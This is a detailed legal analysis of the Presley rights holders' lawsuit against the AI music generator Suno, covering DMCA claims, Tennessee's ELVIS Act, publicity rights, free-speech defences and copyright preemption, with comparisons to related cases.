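The plaintiffs need to connect their songs to the alleged circumvention, and their evidence for the training claim is weaker support for that connection. Suno admitted training on files "accessible on the open Internet", which doesn't show that any particular song came from YouTube. If Suno downloaded a song from an unprotected website, that could support an infringement claim but not a circumvention claim.

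Suno's admission to the labels that it downloaded from YouTube supports their allegation that "many (if not all)" of their recordings came from there. According to Simmons & Simmons, it was largely undisputed in the Munich case that Suno had obtained all six songs by stream ripping. Six famous songs don't show how Suno obtained all 859, but they make the allegation about Presley's biggest hits easy to believe.

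Gerencia's complaint cites a 404 Media report on a July 2026 leak of Suno's training material, which included a "youtube_music" file covering more than two million clips totaling about 113,879 hours. The clips average roughly 3.4 minutes, about the length of a whole song.

Two million clips would be at most about a tenth of the "tens of millions" of recordings Suno admits to using, although other parts of the collection may also have come from YouTube. To prove the claim for each song, the plaintiffs need download records showing that Suno ripped at least one version of it.

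### Credits in headers and footers

According to Fox Rothschild, the plaintiffs say in their section 1202 claim that copyright management information (CMI), which includes a song's title and credits, is typically in the headers and footers of files. They argue that leaving those parts out "is identical to making the deliberate choice to remove CMI from these files".

MP3 files, for example, can store details about a song in tags. An older tag format holds the title, performer and album in the last 128 bytes of the file but has no field for the songwriter. A newer format, usually at the start of the file, has fields for the composer and publisher. The codes described earlier represent only the sound, so the tags are lost when a developer converts the music.

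The Ninth Circuit set a demanding test for such claims in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), which binds the California court. Photographers had sued over software that dropped the embedded credits when it processed their pictures of houses. They lost. Under *Stevens*, a plaintiff must prove knowledge of two things, which lawyers call double scienter:

1. The defendant removed the credits intentionally.
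2. The defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or hide infringement.

For the second part, the plaintiff needs something more specific than a general possibility of infringement, such as a pattern of past conduct that made the result foreseeable.

The headers-and-footers theory is weak on both parts. A developer who extracts only the sound to train a model has not obviously decided to remove anyone's name. The software in *Stevens* did something similar. In their suit against Anthropic, many of the same plaintiffs point to a text-extraction tool that the company allegedly chose because it strips credits. Similar evidence would help them here. For example, if Suno kept each song's genre and tempo but deleted the publisher's name, the deletion would look deliberate.

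The second part is harder still. Gerencia's complaint alleges that Suno removed credits and trained its models to disregard them so that it could conceal infringement. But Suno kept its training files private, so leaving the credits in could not have alerted publishers to the copying.

A fair use win for Suno could also end this claim, because the claim requires an infringement that removing the tags would help or hide. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria found the training to be fair use and then rejected a section 1202 claim for that reason. The Presley plaintiffs could answer that removing the tags also helped Suno produce infringing outputs, but they would need to explain how.

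Other AI cases show that such claims can survive early motions if the complaint is specific enough. The music publishers suing Anthropic lost their first attempt, and in May 2025 Anthropic repeated its objection that they hadn't shown the required knowledge, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lawsuit against AI firm Anthropic*. Judge Lee let the amended claim proceed that October. In the OpenAI case, the New York judge also let a claim for intentional removal go forward, as Barry Sookman's blog notes, but New York courts don't have to follow *Stevens*.

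The two DMCA claims are also in tension. YouTube re-encodes uploaded videos, and the resulting audio streams normally don't carry the original file's tags. The credits appear on the web page instead. So if the plaintiffs prove that Suno ripped a song from YouTube, it becomes harder for them to show that the file had any credits to remove.

The theory may work better for lyrics. Gerencia's complaint alleges that Suno also scraped the lyrics website Genius. A lyrics page can include the songwriters' names and a copyright notice, which a program that saves only the lyrics would omit. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that Suno knew that omitting this information would help or hide infringement.

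## Does Tennessee's ELVIS Act reach a general music generator?

Both voice claims depend on Tennessee law, and much of that law exists because of Presley. When he died in August 1977, it was unclear whether anyone could inherit the right to profit from his identity. In 1980 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, ruled that nobody could. The case involved a foundation that was raising money for a bronze statue of Presley in Memphis by giving donors small pewter copies. The court refused to let the company with the merchandising rights stop the foundation.

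Tennessee's legislature changed the rule with the Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the act protected a person's name, photograph and likeness, and let heirs keep control of them indefinitely if they kept using them. Yamat's *The ELVIS Act* traces the 1984 law to the Presley estate's litigation, but the ruling it cites came three years after the law, in 1987, so the 1980 defeat is a likelier cause.

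The 2024 amendment extended the law to voices and gave it its present name. The legislature passed it on 7 March 2024, and Yamat gives the votes as 93 to 0 in the House and 30 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March, and it took effect on 1 July. Fox Rothschild reports that, according to the complaint, Recording Academy officials who worked on the bill asked Presley's rights holders for their blessing to use the name. There is no federal equivalent. Vermeer (2026) points out in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* that Congress has failed for three years to pass one, the NO FAKES Act.

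### What counts as a voice

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), the text of the ELVIS Act, gives every individual a property right in the use of their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound is the person's actual voice or a simulation.

The plaintiffs can therefore concede that Presley isn't singing on the exhibits without weakening their claim. Vermeer quotes the complaint's description of the tracks as "synthetic and unlicensed uses of Elvis' voice and likeness". The definition doesn't mention AI, and Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* notes that the law also covers human imitators.

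The definition also weakens Suno's denial that listeners could confuse its outputs with a real artist's voice. A listener can identify Presley's voice on "Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock" while knowing that a computer made the recording. Suno could reply that a sound is "attributable" to Presley only if people think he sang it, but that reading is strained because the definition expressly includes simulations.

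The Act doesn't say whether the voice must be recognisable to an ordinary listener or only to a Presley fan, or whether the listener may see the title first.

### How long the right lasts

The right lasts for at least ten years after death. After that, it ends only if someone proves that the heirs or later owners have not used the identity commercially for two years. Under the 2024 amendment, "use" includes the commercial availability of a recording in which the person's voice is readily identifiable.

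Presley's records are still on sale, so his publicity rights are in no danger of lapsing. *Tennessee*, a guide on law professor Jennifer Rothman's website Right of Publicity Roadmap, concludes that such rights could apparently last forever. By comparison, the US copyright in "Can't Help Falling in Love" should expire at the end of 2056.

Suno could argue that Presley had no statutory right in his voice to leave to anyone, because the statute didn't mention voices until nearly 47 years after he died. The plaintiffs can answer that the Act requires the consent of a dead person's heirs and sets no cut-off for the date of death. Excluding Elvis would also be strange, since the law is named for him.

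The ELVIS Act's new voice provisions took effect on 1 July 2024, so a track that Suno made available only before then can't violate them. The two "He Is Still The King" tracks date from October 2026, but the reports give no date for exhibit A-5.

### What the Act prohibits

The statute makes three groups of people liable:

| Who | What they do | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who uses an identity to advertise | Use a name, photograph, voice or likeness to promote goods or services, raise funds or solicit purchases, without consent | The use must be knowing |
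| Someone who publishes a voice | Publish, perform, distribute, transmit or otherwise make a voice or likeness available to the public | That the use was unauthorised |
| Someone who provides a tool | Make available software or other technology whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness | That making the photograph, voice or likeness available was unauthorised |

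The advertising provision comes from the 1984 law, and the publishing and tool provisions were added in 2024. Counsel Stack's *Tenn. Code Ann. § 47-25-1105* (2026) lists no later amendment. The 2024 additions greatly broadened the law. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, federal courts had limited the old statute to advertising and promotion and had excluded performances, websites and creative works. The old statute probably would not have covered a fake Presley song that didn't advertise anything.

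A violation can also be a crime, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and a $2,500 fine, according to Yamat. The Presley case is civil.

The Act exempts certain uses, but only to the extent that the First Amendment protects them:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- portrayals of a person as themselves in an audiovisual work, unless the work is meant to pass as an authentic recording and does
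- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these.

Some users' songs may qualify as parody, but none of the Act's exemptions obviously covers Suno's business. The exemption for portrayals in audiovisual works would help a film in which an actor sings as Presley, but not a song on its own, because an audiovisual work needs pictures.

The Act also lets a record company enforce a singer's rights if it has an exclusive recording contract with the singer or an exclusive licence to distribute the recordings. Sony, as the successor to Presley's label, might therefore be able to bring a voice claim of its own against Suno. But the reports of Sony's two lawsuits describe only federal claims about recordings.

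### Did Suno use Presley's voice to advertise?

The ELVIS Act's advertising provision probably does not reach Suno, because none of the exhibits described in the press is an advertisement for the service. The plaintiffs could argue that Presley's voice promotes Suno by attracting subscribers. But by that reasoning, almost any product that contains a voice would be an advertisement for itself, and the separate publishing provision would be nearly redundant. The advertising provision better fits a user, such as a car dealer who generates a jingle in Presley's voice.

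The plaintiffs could still use it for one thing, objecting to the word "Elvis" in a track title or on a saved Voice, because the publishing and tool provisions don't cover a person's name.

### Did Suno publish his voice?

This provision fits the case best. If anyone can play a track with Presley's voice on Suno's website, Suno is making that voice available to the public. The plaintiffs don't have to show that Suno is mainly a cloning tool or that the track advertised anything. They also don't need to own the song, so the provision is useful for the exhibits that put Presley's voice on other people's compositions.

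It is harder to apply the Act to a track that only the customer who requested it can hear. The statute lists five ways of making a voice available and ends the list with "to the public", which most naturally applies to all five. If so, generating a private track for one customer isn't enough to violate this provision.

The main dispute will be over knowledge. Suno knew that it had no licence from Presley's rights holders, but it can argue that it didn't know a particular track, among the millions on its system, had his voice on it. Under the 2024 amendment, newspapers and broadcasters that carry other people's advertisements are liable if they knew or "reasonably should have known" that the use was unauthorised. The publishing provision leaves out "reasonably should have known", which suggests that carelessness is not enough for liability there.

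The recordings filed in court can help with this, because once the plaintiffs have identified a track and explained why they think the voice is Presley's, Suno can no longer say it was unaware of the complaint. It could still deny that the voice is his. But if Suno left an obvious imitation online after 13 November, the plaintiffs' case would be much simpler for the period after that date than for the months before.

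#### A defence for websites

Suno may also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The law has an exception for intellectual property claims, but courts disagree about whether the exception includes claims under state law. Federal courts in Tennessee have assumed that it includes claims under the state's publicity statute, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that it covers only federal intellectual property claims.

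By suing in California, then, the plaintiffs may have given Suno a defence that it probably would not have had in Nashville, but I doubt it would help Suno much.

The protection covers only material that comes from somebody else, and Suno's own system generates the singing. The defence would be stronger if a user had uploaded a track's vocals.

### Is Suno a tool for producing particular voices?

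The plaintiffs allege that the primary purpose of Suno's technology is to produce identifiable people's voices. This is hard to believe of the service as a whole. Someone who wants a birthday song for an aunt, or a techno track with no singing, isn't asking for a particular person's voice, and nothing in the reported exhibits suggests that such users are a minority. Even if one Suno song in 50 imitated a real singer, imitation would not be the main thing the service does.

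A second problem is that the statute refers to "a particular, identifiable individual's" voice, while the complaint refers to voices in the plural. Read literally, the provision covers only software made to sound like one person. That would be a silly result, because a website could avoid the provision by offering clones of 500 singers instead of one. A judge could sensibly extend it to any tool whose main purpose is cloning real people's voices, but Suno would still have a good argument that this isn't its main purpose.

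The Act doesn't define "primary purpose or function", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that it is unclear how courts will interpret the phrase. The firm advises AI companies to prohibit unauthorised likenesses in their terms and to be careful how they market their tools. Suno can point to its August rules against using a real person's voice without permission. The plaintiffs could cite the allegation in the Isbell case that people who earn commission from Suno teach others to get around its name filter.

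The federal ban on circumvention tools covers a tool if it is primarily designed for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention. Tennessee's provision has only a "primary purpose or function" test, so the plaintiffs can't win on it just by showing that Suno's marketing encouraged some imitation.

The plaintiffs' better option is to target the saved Voice titled "Elvis" rather than the whole service. The Act covers any "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology", and Suno's Voices feature exists to reproduce a particular person's voice. That person is presumably the user in most cases, and has consented. But the "Elvis" Voice may have no function except to produce Presley-like singing. If a court treats it as a tool by itself, the birthday songs and techno tracks that Suno also generates become irrelevant. The tool provision also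 lacks the words "to the public", so it might not matter that only one account holder could use the Voice.

Even then, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the Voice sounds like Presley and that Suno knew what it was providing. A file named "Elvis" might not prove either point, because the user who named it may be called Elvis himself.

### The Johnny Cash case against Coca-Cola

The trust that manages Johnny Cash's estate sued under the Act first, but its case ended without an answer to these questions. It sued Coca-Cola in Nashville on 25 November 2025 over a commercial that ran during college football games. The singer was Shawn Barker, a professional Cash tribute performer. He sang an original song, according to Rolling Stone Italia's *Johnny Cash, gli eredi chiudono la causa contro Coca-Cola per lo spot* (2026).

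The trust alleged that an advertising agency hired a tribute singer to make the commercial sound "as close as possible" to Cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025). It did not accuse Coca-Cola of using AI. The trust also sued under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false endorsements, according to Varona's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coca-Cola Over Soundalike Ad* (2025).

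Coca-Cola (2026) denied the central allegations in its answer of 8 May 2026. It admitted that the voice wasn't Cash's but rejected the label "sound-alike singer", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. Under the Act's definition of a voice, using a different singer is not a defence.

In early December 2026 the two sides agreed to dismiss the case permanently, on undisclosed terms. There was no verdict, despite the headline of American Songwriter's *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit* (2026). Reports of the settlement mention no ruling on what the Act means, so Vermeer overstates the case's effect by describing the Act as a law "tested in court".

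A judgment for the Cash trust would have helped the Presley plaintiffs with the definition of a voice, but it would have done little to clarify whether the act covers music generators, because the advertising provision clearly covers a television commercial.

### The common-law publicity claim

The plaintiffs' second voice claim doesn't depend on the statute. In *Crowell* (1987), a dispute between two foundations that both wanted to use Presley's name, a Tennessee appeals court held that judge-made law protected his right of publicity and that the right survived his death.

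The common-law claim could fill several gaps in the Act. In states that recognise it, the right typically covers commercial use of someone's identity in general, so it might reach Presley's name in a track title. It usually doesn't require proof that the defendant knew the use was unauthorised. It could also cover outputs from before July 2024, when the statute began protecting voices.

However, Tennessee's common law may not protect a voice. The plaintiffs can cite two Ninth Circuit decisions that applied California law. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the court let Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her, and in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) it upheld a verdict for Tom Waits over a snack commercial. *Similarities to Waits v. Frito-Lay, Midler v. Ford* (2026), a post on a right-of-publicity website, cites both cases in discussing the Cash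 suit. Both cases involved deliberate imitation in advertising, and Suno would argue that it makes music rather than commercials and never set out to imitate Presley.

The bigger risk is that the statute has replaced the common-law right. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, federal courts have held that the 1984 version did, and state courts have not yet disagreed. But the statute describes its remedies as "cumulative" and additional to any others the law provides, which suggests that it was not meant to be exclusive.

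The Presley plaintiffs have an argument that most others would lack. Presley died in 1977, seven years before the legislature passed the 1984 law, and *Crowell* held that the law didn't take away rights retroactively. If his heirs already owned a common-law right when he died, they may still own it, even if the statute replaced that right for people who died later. Tennessee's highest court hasn't ruled on whether the common-law right survives death.

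### Why would Tennessee law apply?

A federal court in California generally uses California's rules to decide which state's law governs a state-law claim. Here the court has to decide whether Presley's rights survived his death and whether Suno's conduct violated them, and different states' laws could govern those two questions.

The plaintiffs' argument about Graceland is strong on whether the right survived Presley's death. On that question, the Ninth Circuit has looked to the law of the place where a celebrity was domiciled, or had their permanent home, at death. It did so for Diana, Princess of Wales, in *Cairns v. Franklin Mint* (2002) and for Marilyn Monroe in *Milton Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012). The claimants lost on this point in both cases because neither British law nor New York law at the time recognised the right after death, whereas Tennessee law does.

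It is less clear which state's law applies to Suno's conduct. California courts ask whether the states' laws really differ, whether each state has an interest in applying its own, and which state's policy would suffer more if the court didn't apply that state's law. Tennessee has an interest in protecting its music industry and the property of its former residents. Massachusetts can claim an interest in the rules for a company that built and runs its product there, and that state's main publicity statute covers a person's name, portrait and picture but not voice. Suno could also argue that Tennessee shouldn't regulate what a Massachusetts company offers to listeners in Oregon, though that objection is weaker for tracks that people in Tennessee can play.

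If the plaintiffs lose this argument, they might still have a voice claim under California law. California protects a celebrity's identity for 70 years after death, so Presley's is protected until 2047, and a 2024 amendment covers digital replicas of a dead person's voice in sound recordings. The plaintiffs would probably have to amend their complaint again to use that law, since both of their publicity counts rely on Tennessee law. They would also lose the tool provision and a Tennessee rule that might triple their damages, and the California statute applies only to acts in California.

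Suno might instead ask to move the case to Massachusetts. If the judge transferred it for convenience, the new court would still apply California's choice-of-law rules, so the move alone wouldn't take the ELVIS Act out of the case.

### Is the Act too broad?

Right of Publicity Roadmap calls the Act "sweeping" and says that only the First Amendment appears to limit the new provisions. Read literally, the publishing provision covers far more than AI. It could cover an Elvis impersonator at a Las Vegas wedding chapel, who performs an identifiable voice in public and may know that nobody authorised it. It could also cover a tenant who posts a recording of a rude landlord, because the Act protects every individual, not just celebrities.

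The exemptions don't solve this problem because they apply only where the First Amendment already protects the speaker, who would win without them. A tenant or a tribute singer would have to make a constitutional argument to learn whether an ordinary activity was legal.

Lawyers disagree about how far the new provisions go. JD Supra's *Tennessee Expands Right-of-Publicity Statute to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* finds it unclear whether publishers and technology companies are liable for non-commercial uses. Right of Publicity Roadmap thinks the text settles the question, because the legislature required a commercial purpose only in the advertising provision. That reading is more convincing, but the question matters little to Suno, which charges for its service. Latham & Watkins says both provisions effectively create "a novel form of secondary liability" for people and companies that did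 not themselves use a voice without authorisation.

Yamat thinks the Act's greatest strength is the control it gives artists over their work and identity, but she worries that it could suppress creativity and that anonymous users will be hard to catch. That second worry is a good argument for the publishing and tool provisions. A rights holder can't realistically sue thousands of anonymous people who each made one Presley song, whereas Suno is a single company that could block the songs.

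It also makes sense for the law to reach beyond advertising. When the legislature wrote the 1984 law, the obvious way to exploit a dead singer's fame was to put his face on a product. Now an imitation of the singer can itself be the product, and a law limited to advertising would not cover it.

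## Can free speech or copyright law defeat the voice claims?

Press and law-firm reports describe no court response from Suno in the Presley case. The best guide to its likely defences is a motion it filed three days before the Presley lawsuit began, in the class action led by Jason Isbell. In that motion, Suno relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state-law claims covering the same matters. If either defence fully succeeded against the Presley plaintiffs, it would end both Tennessee counts but not the three federal ones.

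### The Isbell case

Isbell sued Suno in Boston on 31 August 2026 with David Lowery of the band Cracker, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. None of their 17 counts alleges copyright infringement, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*. The plaintiffs rely instead on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and on an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as voiceprints. They allege that Suno measured and stored features of singers' voices, including pitch contours and breath dynamics.

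The musicians appear to have left out copyright claims deliberately. Many musicians have sold the rights in their recordings, but the *Class Action Complaint* argues that performers keep the right to their identity unless they license it separately. It adds that no claim depends on an output reproducing a particular recording. Both points make it harder for Suno to argue that the case is really a copyright dispute. The musicians also say they claim no ownership of any genre or style. Mehta, in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians’ Identities*, calls the theory ambitious because it would make Suno liable for using someone's identity even if it used no photo, direct voice clone or exact recording.

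Suno moved to dismiss on 3 November. Klein (2026) reports in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that Suno defended the use of artists' names as shorthand for a kind of music, comparing a prompt to a producer asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". Suno also argued that Congress chose not to protect musical style, and that these claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime". It objected that the four musicians were suing under the laws of states where none of them lived.

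The musicians answered the last objection on 24 November, when they amended their complaint and added 16 plaintiffs, including The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig and the widows of Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. MusicRadar lists ten home states for the new plaintiffs. With the original four, who live in Tennessee, Georgia, Texas and Florida, the suit now has a plaintiff in each of its 14 states.

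Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day, almost certainly because the complaint it attacked had been replaced. Judges routinely deny such motions without considering the arguments, and *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) says she acted in light of the new complaint. The article also credits her with keeping the case alive, and its headline makes the denial sound like a defeat for Suno, but Suno can make the same arguments again. Federal rules normally give a defendant 14 days to respond to an amended complaint, so a new motion could arrive by 8 December, unless the court has allowed more time.

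Kelley's eventual ruling could matter to the Presley plaintiffs even though it won't bind a judge in California. Isbell lives in Tennessee and invokes its publicity law, so Kelley may have to interpret the ELVIS Act before the California court does.

### How courts weigh publicity rights against free speech

Music is protected speech even when it is sold. It is less settled whether a machine's output is protected. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Suno can argue that people use its product to express themselves, and that a person presumably wrote the lyrics of "He Is Still The King".

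Even protected speech can violate a publicity right. The Supreme Court has ruled on this conflict with free speech only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed at fairs by being shot from a cannon, and a television station showed his entire 15-second act on the news. The Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not excuse the station, since people who could watch the entire act at home had less reason to pay for it.

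The Ninth Circuit limited the reach of that decision in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016). It ruled against a soldier who said that the film *The Hurt Locker* had used his life without permission. The court distinguished him from performers like Zacchini, who had put time and money into an act they could sell. Presley was plainly a performer of that kind.

California courts decide most disputes about celebrities with the transformative-use test, which the state's supreme court adopted in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). Courts ask whether the celebrity's likeness is raw material for something new or "the very sum and substance" of the work. If the answer is unclear, they can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. In *Saderup*, an artist had sold T-shirts with his own charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, and he lost because the drawing was skilful but literal.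 Two years later, the supreme court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm creatures.

The most relevant precedent for Suno is probably *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), about a video game in which players could make accurate figures of the band No Doubt perform songs. Activision argued that the game around the figures was creative, but a California appeals court held that this didn't help, because the figures were literal copies of the band doing what it was famous for. In 2013, the Ninth Circuit reasoned the same way about a college football video game.

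These cases applied California publicity law, and Tennessee's highest court has not chosen a test. But the ELVIS Act's exemptions depend on what the First Amendment protects, which is a federal question. A judge in San Francisco would therefore probably start with the tests the Ninth Circuit already uses.

The transformative-use test is flawed because it penalises accuracy. A careful biographical film resembles its subject far more closely than a comic book about worm people, yet few people would say it deserves less protection. A California appeals court found in 2018 that a realistic television drama about the actress Olivia de Havilland was protected anyway. Suno could use that decision to argue that realism alone can't decide the case. But the drama told a story about de Havilland, whereas most of the Presley exhibits seem to offer his singing itself as the entertainment.

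### Name, style and voice

Suno's comparison with a producer treats a name, a style and a voice as much the same thing. The law doesn't:

| | Who can control it | How strong is a free speech defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as rockabilly with a deep vocal | Nobody | Very strong |
| Name | The person or their heirs, for commercial uses | Strong when the name describes music, weak in an advertisement |
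| Voice | The person or their heirs, in Tennessee and some other states | Weak for a close imitation, stronger for parody or comment |

Typing "Elvis" into a prompt to get 1950s rock and roll is much like a shop putting a "for fans of Elvis" sign over records by other people, as long as the result is only music in that style. Using an artist in an advertisement is different, and Klein reports that Suno withdrew one featuring Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it.

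Voice and style are hard to separate in practice, since a listener recognises Presley partly by how he slides into a note. The trial judge in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* dealt with this by telling jurors that the imitation had to convince people who knew Tom Waits's voice that he was singing, not just remind them of him. Suno would like that standard here. The ELVIS Act requires only that the voice be identifiable, but a judge worried about free speech might read the statute narrowly so that it doesn't cover ordinary rockabilly singers.

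### The speech defence and the Presley tracks

Fox Rothschild points out that the Presley plaintiffs allege Suno's outputs contain Elvis's voice itself, rather than an Elvis "vibe". If the recordings support that, most of Suno's motion in the Isbell case does not address their claim, because the freedom to name an artist as a reference does not include the freedom to sell a copy of the artist's singing.

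Exhibit A-5 would be very hard to defend as speech. An imitation of Presley singing all of "Can't Help Falling in Love" is as literal as the figures in *No Doubt*, and it has him doing exactly what made him famous. Judging by its title, "Elvis in The Jailhouse Rock" also seems to get its value from his fame.

"He Is Still The King" is a better case for Suno because its lyrics are new and mention Presley, and a tribute is a kind of comment on its subject. Still, the lyrics don't obviously need Presley's voice, since a singer can praise him in their own. Using a dead singer's voice to mock the people who profit from him would be a much stronger example of protected speech. None of the exhibits described in the press does that, but the plaintiffs chose what to file and had no reason to include a good parody.

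Presley's rights holders have won a similar argument before. In *Estate of Presley v. Russen* (1981), a federal judge in New Jersey found that the First Amendment was unlikely to protect "The Big El Show", a stage production in which an impersonator reproduced a Presley concert, because it mainly exploited Presley's act without adding much of its own. The ruling was preliminary, applied New Jersey law and is 45 years old. It also fits poorly with later practice, in which most Elvis impersonators have worked without being sued.

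The defence may also depend on who is speaking. A user who writes a satirical song has a strong interest in publishing it, but Suno would be relying on that user's interest to defend a commercial service used by millions. In the football case, the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to the fact that people playing the game could alter the athletes' figures. A judge could follow that reasoning and focus on the voice Suno's system supplies.

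### What copyright law displaces

Preemption asks whether Tennessee may regulate this subject at all. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if it passes two tests:

1. The claim concerns the subject matter of copyright, such as songs and sound recordings.
2. The right it asserts is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as reproducing, distributing or publicly performing a work.

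Suno's best argument comes from Section 114(b), under which soundalikes don't infringe the copyright in a recording. Suno (2025) relied on it in *Justice v. Suno*, arguing that a new recording can infringe an old one only by borrowing "the actual sounds of the original". Suno could now argue that Congress decided to allow soundalikes and that Tennessee has no power to forbid them.

The usual answer is that section 114(b) only describes what the owner of a recording can't stop, and doesn't give anyone a general right to imitate, so other laws can still prohibit imitation. When Congress wrote section 301, the House committee also said that publicity claims would survive if they contained elements different in kind from copyright infringement.

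Most of Presley's recordings predate 15 February 1972, when federal copyright began to cover new sound recordings. The plaintiffs can't avoid preemption on that basis, because Congress extended section 301 to older recordings in 2018.

### Soundalikes and samples

In *Midler v. Ford*, the advertising agency had permission to use the song but not Bette Midler's recording, and told the replacement singer to sound as much like her as possible. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law didn't displace Midler's claim, because a voice is not a fixed work and is "more personal than any work of authorship". In *Waits*, Frito-Lay argued that copyright law displaced the claim over its soundalike, but the court rejected the argument.

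In *Laws v. Sony* (2006), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law displaced a singer's voice claim. Sony had licensed a sample of a 1981 Debra Laws recording from the record company for Jennifer Lopez's "All I Have." Laws sued over the use of her voice, but the court held that her claim was really about the use of a recording.

The Presley claim is much closer to *Midler*. The plaintiffs say a synthetic voice sings things Presley never recorded. The preemption rulings in *Midler* and *Waits* both rest on the nature of a voice, which is no more fixed in a song than in a commercial, so it shouldn't matter here that those cases concerned advertisements.

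Suno's position that its outputs never borrow recorded sounds also weakens its copyright defense to the voice claims. If that position is right, the outputs are imitations, as in *Midler*. To benefit from *Laws*, Suno would have to say that a track contains Presley's actual performance, which would be close to admitting that it infringed Sony's copyright. Suno could instead rely on section 301, which can displace claims over things that copyright covers but doesn't protect. It could argue that a simulated performance falls within the subject matter of sound recordings even though section 114(b) leaves it free to copy.

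*Midler* and *Waits* applied California publicity law, but their preemption rulings interpret federal law, so those rulings bind the Presley judge whichever state's publicity law governs. They don't bind Kelley in Boston, and a Massachusetts court would generally follow its own circuit on preemption if the Presley case were transferred there, so Suno has a reason to ask for a transfer.

### An AI imitation in the same court

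A judge in the Northern District of California, where the Presley case is pending, has already considered whether copyright law displaces claims over an AI voice. David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, sued Google over the male voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts. He says the voice copies his sound, cadence and mannerisms. Google moved the case from state to federal court, arguing that copyright law displaced his claims.

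On 23 July 2026, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent Greene's case against Google back to state court. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), he wrote that Greene was complaining about the system's output, an imitation of his voice, and not about the recordings allegedly fed into it. Google argued that *Midler* covered only human mimics. Breyer disagreed and called Greene's claims "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

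That is the most useful recent ruling for the Presley plaintiffs, though Greene had an easier fight than they will. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) explains that Google had to overcome a strong presumption against moving cases into federal court, with every ambiguity counting against it. Breyer also needed to decide only the first of the two tests. He therefore did not rule on Greene's argument about the second, made in *David L. Greene Motion to Remand v. Google* (2026), that publicity claims require the taking of someone's identity and copyright claims do not.

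The second test could be harder for the ELVIS Act. One provision makes it illegal to publish, perform, distribute or transmit a voice, and several of those verbs also appear in the Copyright Act's exclusive rights. Unlike the claims in *Midler* and *Waits*, this provision doesn't require an advertisement or any other particular commercial use. The plaintiffs can say that it protects an identifiable person instead of a work, which is a real difference. They probably can't rely on its knowledge requirement, since courts usually hold that requiring a state of mind isn't enough to distinguish a claim from a copyright claim. This provision fits Suno's conduct best, but it is also the most exposed to preemption. The tool provision is safer, because supplying software isn't one of copyright's exclusive rights.

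Breyer also noted that a claim based on the copying itself would fail. This is a risk for the Presley plaintiffs, who allege in their complaint that Presley's identity "was stolen and is stored on servers", the Los Angeles Times reports. If they seek voice damages because Suno trained on Presley's records, that part looks like a copyright claim, which belongs to Sony. A claim about tracks that people can hear is much safer.

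Five days after Breyer's order, another federal court in California held in *Delacruz v. Roc Nation* that copyright law displaced a publicity claim. A model had allegedly allowed Roc Nation to use her photographs on social media, but the company put her image on billboards. In *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented to being in ad*, Tushnet (2026) doubts that result. But the two decisions can be reconciled, because the billboards used the model's actual image, while Greene objected to an imitation.

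Suno has no preemption ruling of its own to cite. In *Justice*, it argued that a Tennessee consumer-protection claim was preempted. The judge dismissed the claim, but only because the plaintiffs never defended it. They had cited the statute by mistake, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*.

### Why the answer may vary by exhibit

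The preemption defense is weakest for "He Is Still The King" and other songs Presley never recorded, because the plaintiffs can't be complaining about the reuse of a recording that doesn't exist. The claim over A-5 is slightly more vulnerable. If its vocal followed the 1961 performance breath by breath, Suno could argue that the track imitated one fixed performance rather than Presley's voice in general. But the singer in *Midler* was also copying a particular record, and Midler still won.

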